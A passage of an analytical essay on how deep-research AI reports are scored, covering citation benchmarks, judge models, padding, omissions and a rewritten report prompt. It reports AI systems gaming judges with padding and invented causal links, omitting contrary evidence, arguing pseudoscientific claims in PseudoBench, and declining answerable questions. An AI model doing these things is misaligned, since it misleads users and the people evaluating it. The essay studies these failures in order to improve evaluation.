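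Padding alone may not raise the score. The judge's instructions define comprehensiveness as breadth, depth and relevance, and a history of the hospital building would probably meet none of the criteria for a question about nurses' sleep. An invented connection is more likely to score well, because the benchmark defines insight partly as deep analysis of "causes, impacts, and trends". For example, "Medication errors rose because the nurses slept too little" sounds more insightful than stating the two facts separately.

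The judge also has no sources to check such a sentence against. Before scoring, a model removes all citations and reference lists from the report, because Du and colleagues found that complicated citation formats could interfere with the judge's scoring. A report therefore can't raise its score with a long reference list, as it could with the preference model Naboulsi built. But removing citations also lets a report score well on RACE with poor citations or none.

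In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) rescored reports from several commercial systems. In an extreme case, Kimi's and OpenAI's research systems got nearly the same RACE scores, 46.5 and 46.7, although their average citation accuracy was 20.8% and 73.2%. Kimi's accuracy may be low partly because a report without usable citations counts as 0%, but the lack of usable citations had no visible effect on its RACE score either.

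Du and colleagues compared RACE's scores with experts' preferences among four systems' reports on 50 Chinese tasks. RACE matched the experts' choice between two reports 71.3% of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched each other (68.4%). Each expert spent about an hour and a half on a set of four reports, or about 22 minutes each. That is enough time to judge how well a report reads and what it covers, but not to check dozens of citations. The agreement is therefore good evidence that RACE reflects readers' impressions, but little evidence that it measures faithfulness.

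### Counting supported citations

FACT does check the citations, using a judge model to assess whether each cited page supports the statement attached to it, much as Chen and colleagues' procedure does. On a sample of 100 statements, the model's verdicts matched people's for 96% of the statements people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported.

The benchmark then reports two numbers:

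- Citation accuracy = supported pairs of statement and page ÷ all such pairs, calculated for each task and then averaged
- Effective citations = the average number of supported pairs per task

Neither number counts statements without a citation, and neither depends on whether a statement helps answer the question.

The two imaginary reports from ten sources show what follows. Report B, whose writer had to use them all, adds 5 irrelevant claims and 3 invented links to Report A's claims. If every claim cites one page, FACT gives these results:

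| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations checked | 12 | 20 |
| Citation accuracy | 92% | 80% |
| Effective citations | 11 | 16 |

Report B gains five effective citations, all of them padding. Adding a citation can never lower the count, since a supported citation adds one and an unsupported one adds nothing. A developer choosing by effective citations would therefore pick B, even though A has higher accuracy.

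Real systems differ in the same way. In the original results, Google's system averaged 111.2 effective citations at 81.4% accuracy, and Perplexity's averaged 31.3 at 90.2%. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives about 137 citations per report for Google and 35 for Perplexity, of which about 25 and 3 were unsupported. These figures are approximate because the accuracy figures are averages over tasks. Google's reports contained far more supported statements, but also more than seven times as many unsupported ones. Whether that makes them more useful depends on how many of the supported statements a reader needed, which FACT doesn't measure.

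### Duplicate sources and claims that need several

Shi and colleagues warn that duplicate and weak sources can inflate FACT scores. They give the example of posts on Baijiahao, a Chinese publishing platform, which often copy material from better sites. A system that filters out these copies will have fewer effective citations than one that cites them all. FACT removes a repeated fact only when the report cites the same page for it again, so a report that cites five copies of one news story could get five effective citations. Shi and colleagues also point out that a report with eight citations can't get more than eight effective ones, however good it is.

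They raise a second problem while explaining a result of their own. Their research system keeps a graph of the people, concepts and relations it has found, and uses gaps in the graph to choose new searches. In one task about the investors Duan, Buffett and Munger, the graph had no link between Duan and the idea of opportunity cost, so the system searched for one. Searching for evidence of a link before writing about it should help to prevent invented connections. But when Shi and colleagues added the graph to a version of the system that used only an outline, citation accuracy fell:

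| System running on GPT-5 | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| RACE score | 51.17 | 53.08 |
| Citation accuracy | 61.15% | 57.55% |
| Effective citations | 66.06 | 79.65 |

By the same rough division, the reports went from about 108 citations to 138, and fewer than half of the 30 added citations had support. The pattern was the same with GPT-4.1.

Shi and colleagues argue that most of this drop comes from checking citations one at a time, which penalizes sound claims that combine sources. In 20 random cases, they had the judge read all the citations for a claim together, and accuracy was 90.5% with the graph and 90.4% without it.

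A writer told to use every source will probably write more claims that combine sources, so FACT could exaggerate the harm of that instruction. But 20 cases is a small sample, the researchers had an interest in explaining away their system's lower accuracy, and a joint check can accept claims that invent a connection between sources. The joint check shows that FACT is too strict with some sound claims, but it doesn't show that the added claims were as reliable as the others.

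The choice of judge also has a large effect on FACT scores. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of the original Gemini model to score the commercial systems' reports from the benchmark. Google's system had 53.4 effective citations, less than half its original number, at 72.1% accuracy. The published reports or the cited pages may have changed between the two evaluations, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, effective citation counts from different papers are not comparable.

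*DeepResearch Bench II*, a successor to the benchmark, drops FACT and uses a detailed rubric to score how many relevant facts a report recovers. Citing five copies of a story should not raise this score, but irrelevant material that matches no rubric item does not lower it. The version with the graph also scored slightly higher on this measure, at 34.2 compared with 32.2.

### A broad survey against a selective one

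*ScholarStack* (ScholarSeed AI Team, 2026) compared a system that cites very widely with one that cites selectively. The first, the team's own system, built at Alibaba, turns papers into a store of facts, categories and summaries before it writes. It retrieved about 100 papers for each of 25 survey topics in machine learning. The second, Claude Code's deep research workflow running Claude Opus 4.8, cited an average of 13.

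The team compared the papers each system cited with those in an expert survey on the same topic. Reference precision is the share of a system's cited papers that the experts also cited. Unlike citation precision, it doesn't depend on what the report says about a paper. A judge model also rated the surveys from 0 to 10 on the four RACE qualities, this time without a reference report.

| | ScholarStack | Claude Code | First 13 papers cited by ScholarStack |
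|---|---|---|---|
| Reference precision | 0.260 | 0.553 | 0.603 |
| Papers shared with the experts | 637 | 171 | 196 |
| Comprehensiveness | 9.23 | 7.04 | Not scored |
| Insight | 9.30 | 7.43 | Not scored |
| Readability | 8.81 | 7.88 | Not scored |

The judge preferred the broad surveys on every quality, even though nearly three-quarters of the papers in them were absent from the experts' lists. The score may therefore reward quantity. However, a paper that the experts left out can still be relevant, and the broad surveys also contained almost four times as many of the papers that the experts cited.

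The last column compares the two systems on an equal number of papers. When the team kept only the first 13 papers its system cited for each topic, in retrieval order, precision was slightly higher than Claude Code's. Its search was therefore at least as good at finding central papers, and breadth doesn't explain its whole advantage. The remaining papers were much less central. By subtraction, about 21% of them appear in the experts' lists, compared with 60% of the first 13.

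This comparison can't show whether the extra papers caused the higher quality scores. The team shortened the reference lists without rewriting the surveys, so the judge never scored a survey written from 13 papers. The two systems also used different models and workflows. To test the effect of breadth, the ScholarSeed team would need to have its own system write each survey twice, once from 13 papers and once from 100, and then check the claims in both.

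### Whether judges prefer longer reports

A judge model might also favor a long report for its length alone. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a known risk of automated comparison but does not measure it. The studies of DeepResearch Bench, the graph-based system and ScholarStack don't measure it either, so the size of the effect on research reports remains uncertain.

Some evaluators try to prevent judges from rewarding quantity by adding a line to the prompt. The ScholarSeed team told its judge that "more is not better" when comparing plans for experiments. Plans written without a special procedure included an average of 22.9 experiments. Plans written with one included 18.6 or 18.7, depending on how the model accessed the earlier research, and the judge preferred these shorter plans in 32 and 34 of 38 cases. This doesn't show that the warning worked, because the procedure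 probably improved the plans in other ways and the team never ran the comparison without the warning. The scoring prompt that Du and colleagues published for RACE contains no such warning.

To test directly whether a judge rewards padding, an evaluator could add a thousand words of true, correctly cited but irrelevant material to a set of reports and have the judge score both versions. If the padded versions scored higher, the judge would be rewarding padding.

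### Separating essential references from optional ones

One correction is to stop treating all references as equally valuable. In *PaperOrchestra*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for a Google system that writes machine learning papers from research notes. They had a model divide the references in each of 200 published papers into two groups. Must-cite references include the methods, datasets and measures that the paper directly depends on, while good-to-cite references supply background. A typical paper had about 14 must-cite references and 45 good-to-cite ones.

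The separation makes the effect of extra citations much clearer. These are the results for papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference:

| | Single model call | PaperOrchestra |
|---|---|---|
| References per paper | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| Must-cite references found | 60.8% | 63.6% |
| Good-to-cite references found | 2.8% | 15.9% |

PaperOrchestra cited about four times as many papers but found hardly any more of the essential ones. Multiplying the percentage of references found in each group by the average number in that group suggests that only about 6 of its roughly 36 added references were in the original paper. On papers from ICLR, another conference, the gain in essential references was somewhat larger, from 48.4% to 54.5%. Song and colleagues regard the additional background as a strength, and it may well be one for a paper's introduction. A developer who wants a short report could look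 at the essential references alone.

They also had judge models score the introduction and the review of earlier work. The judge can deduct 5 to 10 points out of 100 for "citation dumping" and must give no more than 60 for critical analysis if the text mostly describes one paper after another. These rules should make it harder to gain points by listing sources.

But the same prompt rewards quantity. It gives the judge the average number of citations in papers from that conference. A review with less than half that number can usually get no more than 55 for coverage, even if it cites everything essential. A writer who left out 35 background references would risk that limit unless the judge treated the field as an exception. A review with more than 1.5 times the average can earn a bonus of 3 to 7 points if its citations are relevant and well integrated.

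The judges' scores for these reviews also correlated weakly with human ratings, at 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.28 for GPT-5, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for whole papers were much higher, at 0.57 and 0.65. Song and colleagues found that the models gave higher scores to visible structure, such as a paragraph that moves from problem to gap to solution, while the human experts preferred dense, factual writing. On the CVPR papers, Gemini gave PaperOrchestra's reviews 78.3 points and the original papers' reviews 71.1. But people who compared the system's reviews with the originals from both conferences preferred the original 57% of the time.

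### Comparing reports side by side

Wu and colleagues combined separate scores with direct comparisons. They collected 360 reports by nine systems on 40 tasks and wrote 1,099 criteria, which human reviewers edited before scoring began. The judge first checks each report alone, for example on whether it answers the question. It then compares two reports on their reasoning, synthesis and readability, including how efficiently a reader can get through them, so padding should lower a report's score. If an important claim looks doubtful, the judge can request a check of the cited page and, if necessary, a further search.

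On 80 pairs of reports, this method agreed with people's overall preference 86.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the scoring methods of the benchmarks that supplied the tasks. But a judge that was shown both reports and asked which was better agreed 83.8% of the time, and the difference from the full method could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing the reports directly.

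Overall agreement between people and the judge was 86.3% with or without the evidence checks. Perhaps the checks rarely found a fault serious enough to change the result, or people's preferences didn't depend much on such faults. Agreement was lowest, at 58.8%, when they compared the quality of the evidence. A judge can therefore predict which report people will like without being good at telling which one is better supported.

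Wu and colleagues also edited 40 reports to make them better, worse or different but equally good, and had people confirm the results. The judge had to detect the direction of each change. The full method recognized 32 of 40 improvements, compared with 12 for RACE. It recognized only 19 of the 40 worsened reports, and RACE recognized 20. The researchers chose each method's threshold for a tie using these same reports, so all these figures are probably somewhat inflated.

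Comparing reports directly helped most with judging edits to readability. The full method judged 84% of these edits correctly, compared with 24% for a version that scored each report separately. Separate scoring did better on edits to the evidence. A developer testing an instruction to use every source could therefore compare reports directly to look for clutter, but would still need to check the claims against their sources.

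## Asking for coverage without forcing use

A report can cite every claim correctly and still mislead readers by leaving out contrary evidence. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a conservative German newspaper's article on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The article reported that only half of the respondents considered ARD's programs politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left. It didn't mention that another 19% considered ARD conservative. Both published figures were correct, but without the third, readers could easily conclude that the public shared the newspaper's view of ARD.

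This is the best argument for telling a model to include every finding. A writer with that instruction would have had to report the 19%. Citation checks can't detect this kind of omission, because they cover only the claims a report makes.

### Omissions and one-sided answers

A research agent can leave out its best evidence without giving readers of its notes any reason to doubt them. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) constructs an example to test judge models, in which an agent looks for studies on whether more stimulating housing reduces brain inflammation in mice. The agent finds a review and an experiment, both reporting that it does. The paper's altered version of the agent's notes omits both and says that the search largely returned studies of ordinary aging.

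In some tasks, omissions are far more common than inventions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' long answers about papers on microbes and cancer with experts' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had 68 omissions and no hallucinations or distortions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's had 64 omissions and 2 hallucinations or distortions. But Pro also made 51 points that the papers supported and the experts had not mentioned, and Flash made 62, so some of the omissions may reflect a different choice of what to include.

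Reports from deep research systems often lack details that the user asked for. In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 203 practical questions on subjects such as company research and government data. Experts wrote about 20 criteria for each question, 4,014 in all. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, met 63.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance. Claude Opus 5 met 56.1%, and the other ten met less than half. The researchers identify missing details as one of three recurring failures, in which a fluent report covers the general topic but omits the names, figures or dates that the user requested. They don't say how many criteria were unmet because of omissions and how many because of errors.

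Agents that wrote longer reports tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.60), which fits the argument for exhaustive instructions. But Hy4 Preview scored 49.7% with reports of about 10,000 characters, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 43.1% with about 12,000. As under the rubric in *DeepResearch Bench II*, agents probably lose few points for irrelevant additions.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested directly for one-sidedness. In August 2025, they asked public search and research products 168 leading debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. They also asked 135 questions from experts, and had a judge model check whether each relevant statement was supported by at least one source the product listed.

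| System | Sources per answer | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| You.com ARI | 198.6 | 0% | 62.9% |
| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 63.1% | 74.6% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 80.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 54.7% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 69.7% | 58.9% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 63.1% | 97.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 94.8% | 90.2% |

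ARI, the system with by far the most sources, was the only one that never gave a one-sided answer, and the system with the fewest was one-sided most often. The systems in between show no clear pattern, and the products differ in much more than their number of sources. Having many sources also didn't make ARI's answers faithful, since the sources it listed did not support 62.9% of its relevant statements.

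The published table may contain mistakes, because the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100% for ARI and both GPT-5 systems, although the two measure different things. A one-sided answer may also reflect the question, since a user who asks why something is impossible has asked for one side. Still, GPT-5's deep research gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, so it could evidently find material for both sides.

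### How systematic reviews account for unused studies

Medical researchers who write systematic reviews also have to show that they haven't left out inconvenient evidence. In a systematic review, researchers search for all earlier research on a narrow question and select studies by explicit criteria. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used guideline for reporting these reviews. Reviewers who follow it publish a flow diagram that accounts for every record their search returned.

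*Effectiveness of hyaluronic acid vs. surgical and non-surgical methods for Papilla Reconstruction* reviews treatments that rebuild the gum between teeth, and its numbers show how this works.

| Step | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | – | 729 |
| Remove duplicates | 88 | 641 |
| Screen titles and abstracts | 612 | 29 |
| Obtain full texts | 15 | 14 |
| Read full texts | 11 | 3 |

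The reviewers accounted for 729 records and based their findings on three trials. They gave a separate reason for each of the 11 articles they read in full and rejected, but only a total and a general reason for the 612 they rejected earlier. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* recommends this extra detail for studies that seem to meet the criteria but don't. Readers can also check the account. In this review, for example, the caption of the table of rejected articles gives the number as 16, but the text gives it as 11.

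Another review, *Efficacy and safety of botulinum toxin type a for upper-limb essential tremor*, gave each record one of four labels: included, excluded, awaiting clarification, or linked to another report of the same study. A research system could apply the last label to copies of the same news story.

A developer can ask a model to account for every source without asking it to use every source in its argument. To account for a source, the model tells the reader whether and how the source was used. In a report on sleep, for example, it could list a history of the hospital building as "not used, nothing about sleep." If the model had to use that source, it would need to find a place for it in the report.

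A full account doesn't by itself prevent bias, because a reviewer could reject every unwelcome study and still report each rejection in the diagram. The criteria for including a study have to concern its subject and methods, not which side its results support. The gum reviewers, for example, selected studies by their patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes and design. The 19% who considered ARD conservative belonged in the newspaper article by this kind of criterion, because they had answered the same question as the 22%.

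### Permission to report a shortfall

The simplest change to a prompt that asks for exhaustive coverage is to let the model write that the evidence has run out. In Barali and Paudel's experiment with lists, this permission, including the option of writing "N/A", reduced padding but also made the models omit more true items.

An older experiment shows how much the effect can vary between models. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), four models answered short factual questions from retrieved passages. The researchers then added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. The table gives the results for questions that people had typed into Google.

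| Model | Faithfulness, before and after | Correctness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.5 → 96.3 | 58.0 → 34.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 96.6 → 98.9 | 54.0 → 50.5 |
| Alpaca | 80.9 → 79.2 | 48.8 → 48.0 |
| Llama-2 | 83.3 → 76.5 | 59.3 → 44.0 |

The same sentence made two models more faithful and two less faithful. GPT-3.5 gained the most, but it declined to answer 39.0% of the time even when it was given the right passage, up from 2.2%.

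Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which measured faithfulness as the share of an answer's words that appeared in the passages. "I don't know" counted as faithful, which helped GPT-3.5. Llama-2 often explained why it couldn't answer, and the explanation lowered its score because those words weren't in the passages.

All four models are now obsolete, so the only lesson that still applies is that a developer has to test such a line on the model that will write the reports. The line may also do less harm in a report than in a short answer, because the writer can say that the sources don't cover one point and go on to the next.

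### Deciding what is relevant before writing

A system can also filter its sources before the writer sees them. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) describes a system that does this and writes reports with text and images. Without the filter, the score for the content of its sections fell from 41.7 to 27.6. This is good evidence that the filter improved quality in that system, but the score doesn't measure faithfulness separately.

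The wording of the filter affects which claims a model keeps. *T-FIX* (2025) used a model to select claims that helped explain another model's prediction. When asked for claims that were "important," "useful" or "related," the model chose inconsistently and kept many that merely restated the prediction. It did better when told explicitly that the input had to support each claim and that the claim had to help explain the prediction. Asking for a reason also improved its choices. The paper gives no figures for these comparisons.

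The filter prompt in *FAIR-RAG* (2025), by contrast, includes the rule "When in doubt, KEEP the document". It treats a document as useful if it contains facts about anything the question names. The history of the hospital building would pass, because the question names the hospital. Keeping doubtful documents is sensible in a search step, where discarding the one page with the answer could leave the question unanswered. But if the writer then has to use whatever passes, the filter will do little to prevent padding.

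Even a stricter filter may let too much through, as happened when Al Kalbani and colleagues had tools classify articles one at a time.

Another approach is to assign sources to sections of an outline before writing. *DeepSurvey* (2026) describes a system that writes surveys of research this way. Removing its writing component, which works from the outline, hurt synthesis and organization more than comprehensiveness, which fell from 8.9 to 8.0. Removing the component that collects papers lowered comprehensiveness to 3.3. Coverage in this system therefore came mostly from the search, so a developer who wants more coverage should probably improve the search before changing the writer's instructions.

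### A table of unused sources

A table at the end of a report could list each source the writer didn't use, with a short reason. None of the studies discussed here tested such a table in a research report, but several results suggest it would help.

Some products already list sources that they don't cite. You.com's deep research listed about 57 sources per answer, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that it left 66.3% of them, or about 38, uncited. Readers couldn't tell whether the system had rejected these sources, found them redundant or never read them. Listing them under the heading "Not used" would at least remove the impression that they support the answer.

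Written reasons can help people notice mistakes. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) compared how people and models selected studies for reviews of software research. In one review, both human screeners missed a study on time pressure in a software team that both models selected. After reading the models' reasons, the people changed some of their decisions. A user who reads "Not used: covers day nurses only" could likewise object that day nurses matter too.

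A table would also give an automatic checker specific items to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that judge models were poor at detecting what a clinical note had left out. Rewording the question and taking votes didn't solve this, but it worked to give the judge a list of facts and have it check whether the note contained each one. A research system already has such a list in its search notes.

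If the checker sends missing findings back to the writer, though, the writer should be allowed to reply that it left one out on purpose. Otherwise it may pad the report, as Barali and Paudel's models padded their lists after an error message.

The table also has drawbacks. It makes the report longer, and the model has to fill every cell in the "reason" column. A model that saw only three notes from a page may invent a reason for rejecting it. PRISMA suggests a way to limit this, which is to give individual reasons only for near misses and a single total for everything clearly off topic. The model should also be able to write "not read".

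### A ban on uncited information

Banning uncited information may have slightly improved citation scores in the system Hirsch and colleagues tested. Such a ban limits what a writer can add from memory, but it doesn't limit padding.

Strict rules about evidence can also discourage interpretation, as Al Kalbani and colleagues suspected of their own prompt. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes other side effects of training a model to raise the share of its sentences that its sources support. The model can raise this share by copying more, writing less, writing emptier sentences or refusing to answer. A ban in a prompt is much milder than training, but a developer who compares prompts by this share could still choose one with the same side effects. The developer should also check the length, the amount of copied text and the number of refusals.

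### Exact quotations

A prompt can require a quotation for every claim, so that readers can check the claim without opening the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this requirement with 14 models and 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. All the models worked from the same retrieved sections. A program checked that each quotation occurred in the guideline, and a judge model then checked whether it supported every detail of the claim.

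The researchers also ran the test with one instruction changed. Instead of "a SHORT verbatim passage", they asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". The table gives the results for five of the models, as shares of all their claims.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports claim | The same, with the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
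| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

Most of the models copied accurately but chose quotations that didn't support the whole claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" and attached a passage that recommended the aspirin but didn't mention when to start. Many such claims were still faithful to the guidelines. When the judge searched the sections that Opus had read, it found support for 316 more claims, which raised the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%.

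In this test, claims that turned an association into a cause were very rare, and the judge found at most five per model. But clinical guidelines mostly contain finished recommendations, so a writer using them has less reason to invent links than one combining separate studies.

The new instruction raised the share of fully supported claims for 13 of the 14 models. Most models made about as many claims as before, so they didn't improve by writing less. Their quotations were 27% longer on average, so readers have more to check. GPT-4.1 mini did worse because it gave exact quotations for fewer claims. Some gains are smaller than the table suggests. Opus scored about 43% in two repeats with the original instruction, so its gain over the average of the three runs is about 13 points rather than 17. The new instruction also dropped the word "SHORT", so either that change or the added requirement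 could have helped.

Requiring quotations is the best-tested of the alternatives, but it addresses only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues designed their questions to be answerable from the guidelines, so they didn't test what happens when the evidence is missing. Like ordinary citations, quotations don't prevent padding or omission. Both figures in the newspaper's article about ARD would have passed a quotation check.

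### Removing the pressure to support a claim

Developers can sometimes improve a prompt by deleting lines. *PseudoBench*, the test in which Codex wrote reports on pseudoscientific ideas, shows how much difference this can make. The original prompt told Codex to choose methods and material "more favorable to supporting the proposition". It also told Codex not to soften the claim or check it against outside facts, and to prioritize a complete report if some of the analysis fell short.

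The neutral prompt left out these lines and added no warning about pseudoscience. The reports' average score for alignment with the false claim fell from 77.6 to 42.5, and for persuasiveness from 74.2 to 19.7. The judge's ratings agreed closely with a human annotator's on a sample of 100 Codex reports, so the differences are probably real.

Codex still supported about half of the claims, so removing the pressure was not enough. The researchers removed several lines at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. For ordinary research, the result is a reason to write "assess whether" instead of "show that" in a prompt, and to avoid telling a model to finish every section no matter what.

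### An exhaustive prompt, rewritten

The final-report prompt in ORKG's program includes the line "aim for 3 or more pages, include ALL the learnings from research". Before replacing this line with a request for quotations and reasons, a developer would have to change the program to give each note a number, the address of its page and an exact extract.

The new prompt could then contain these lines:

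| Line in the new prompt | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Answer the question from the numbered extracts. Leave out any fact that you cannot cite. | **Tested** in one research system, with a gain that could be due to chance |
| Before writing, mark each extract as relevant or irrelevant, with a reason. An extract is relevant if it helps answer the question or counts against a likely answer. | **Partly tested:** filters and explicit conditions helped in other tasks, but not with this wording |
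| Judge relevance by what an extract is about, never by which side it supports. | **Only reasonable** |
| Include any relevant finding that would change the answer. You may leave out repetition. | **Only reasonable** |
| Write as much as the evidence supports. If it leaves part of the question open, say which part. | **Tested** on lists and short answers, where some models also left out more or declined too often |
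| For each claim, quote a passage that supports every point in it. | **Tested** on clinical questions, where it helped 13 of 14 models |
| State a cause, trend or agreement only if the extracts show it. | **Partly tested:** a similar rule about consensus didn't stop three tools from overstating agreement |
| After the report, list the near misses that you didn't use, with reasons. Give one total for duplicates and one for off-topic pages. | **Only reasonable** |

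The rewrite also drops the three-page minimum and the line in ORKG's general instructions that permits speculation. Nobody has tested these lines together, and they may interfere with each other. For example, a model that must quote support for every point may leave out a relevant finding because it is hard to quote.

For the question about the nurses, the new prompt should produce a very short report. It would say that 40% of the surveyed nurses slept less than six hours a night, quote the survey, and add that none of the sources cover how much sleep the nurses need. The list below it would have one near miss, the medication error figures, which don't measure sleep. The building's history would appear only in the total of off-topic pages.
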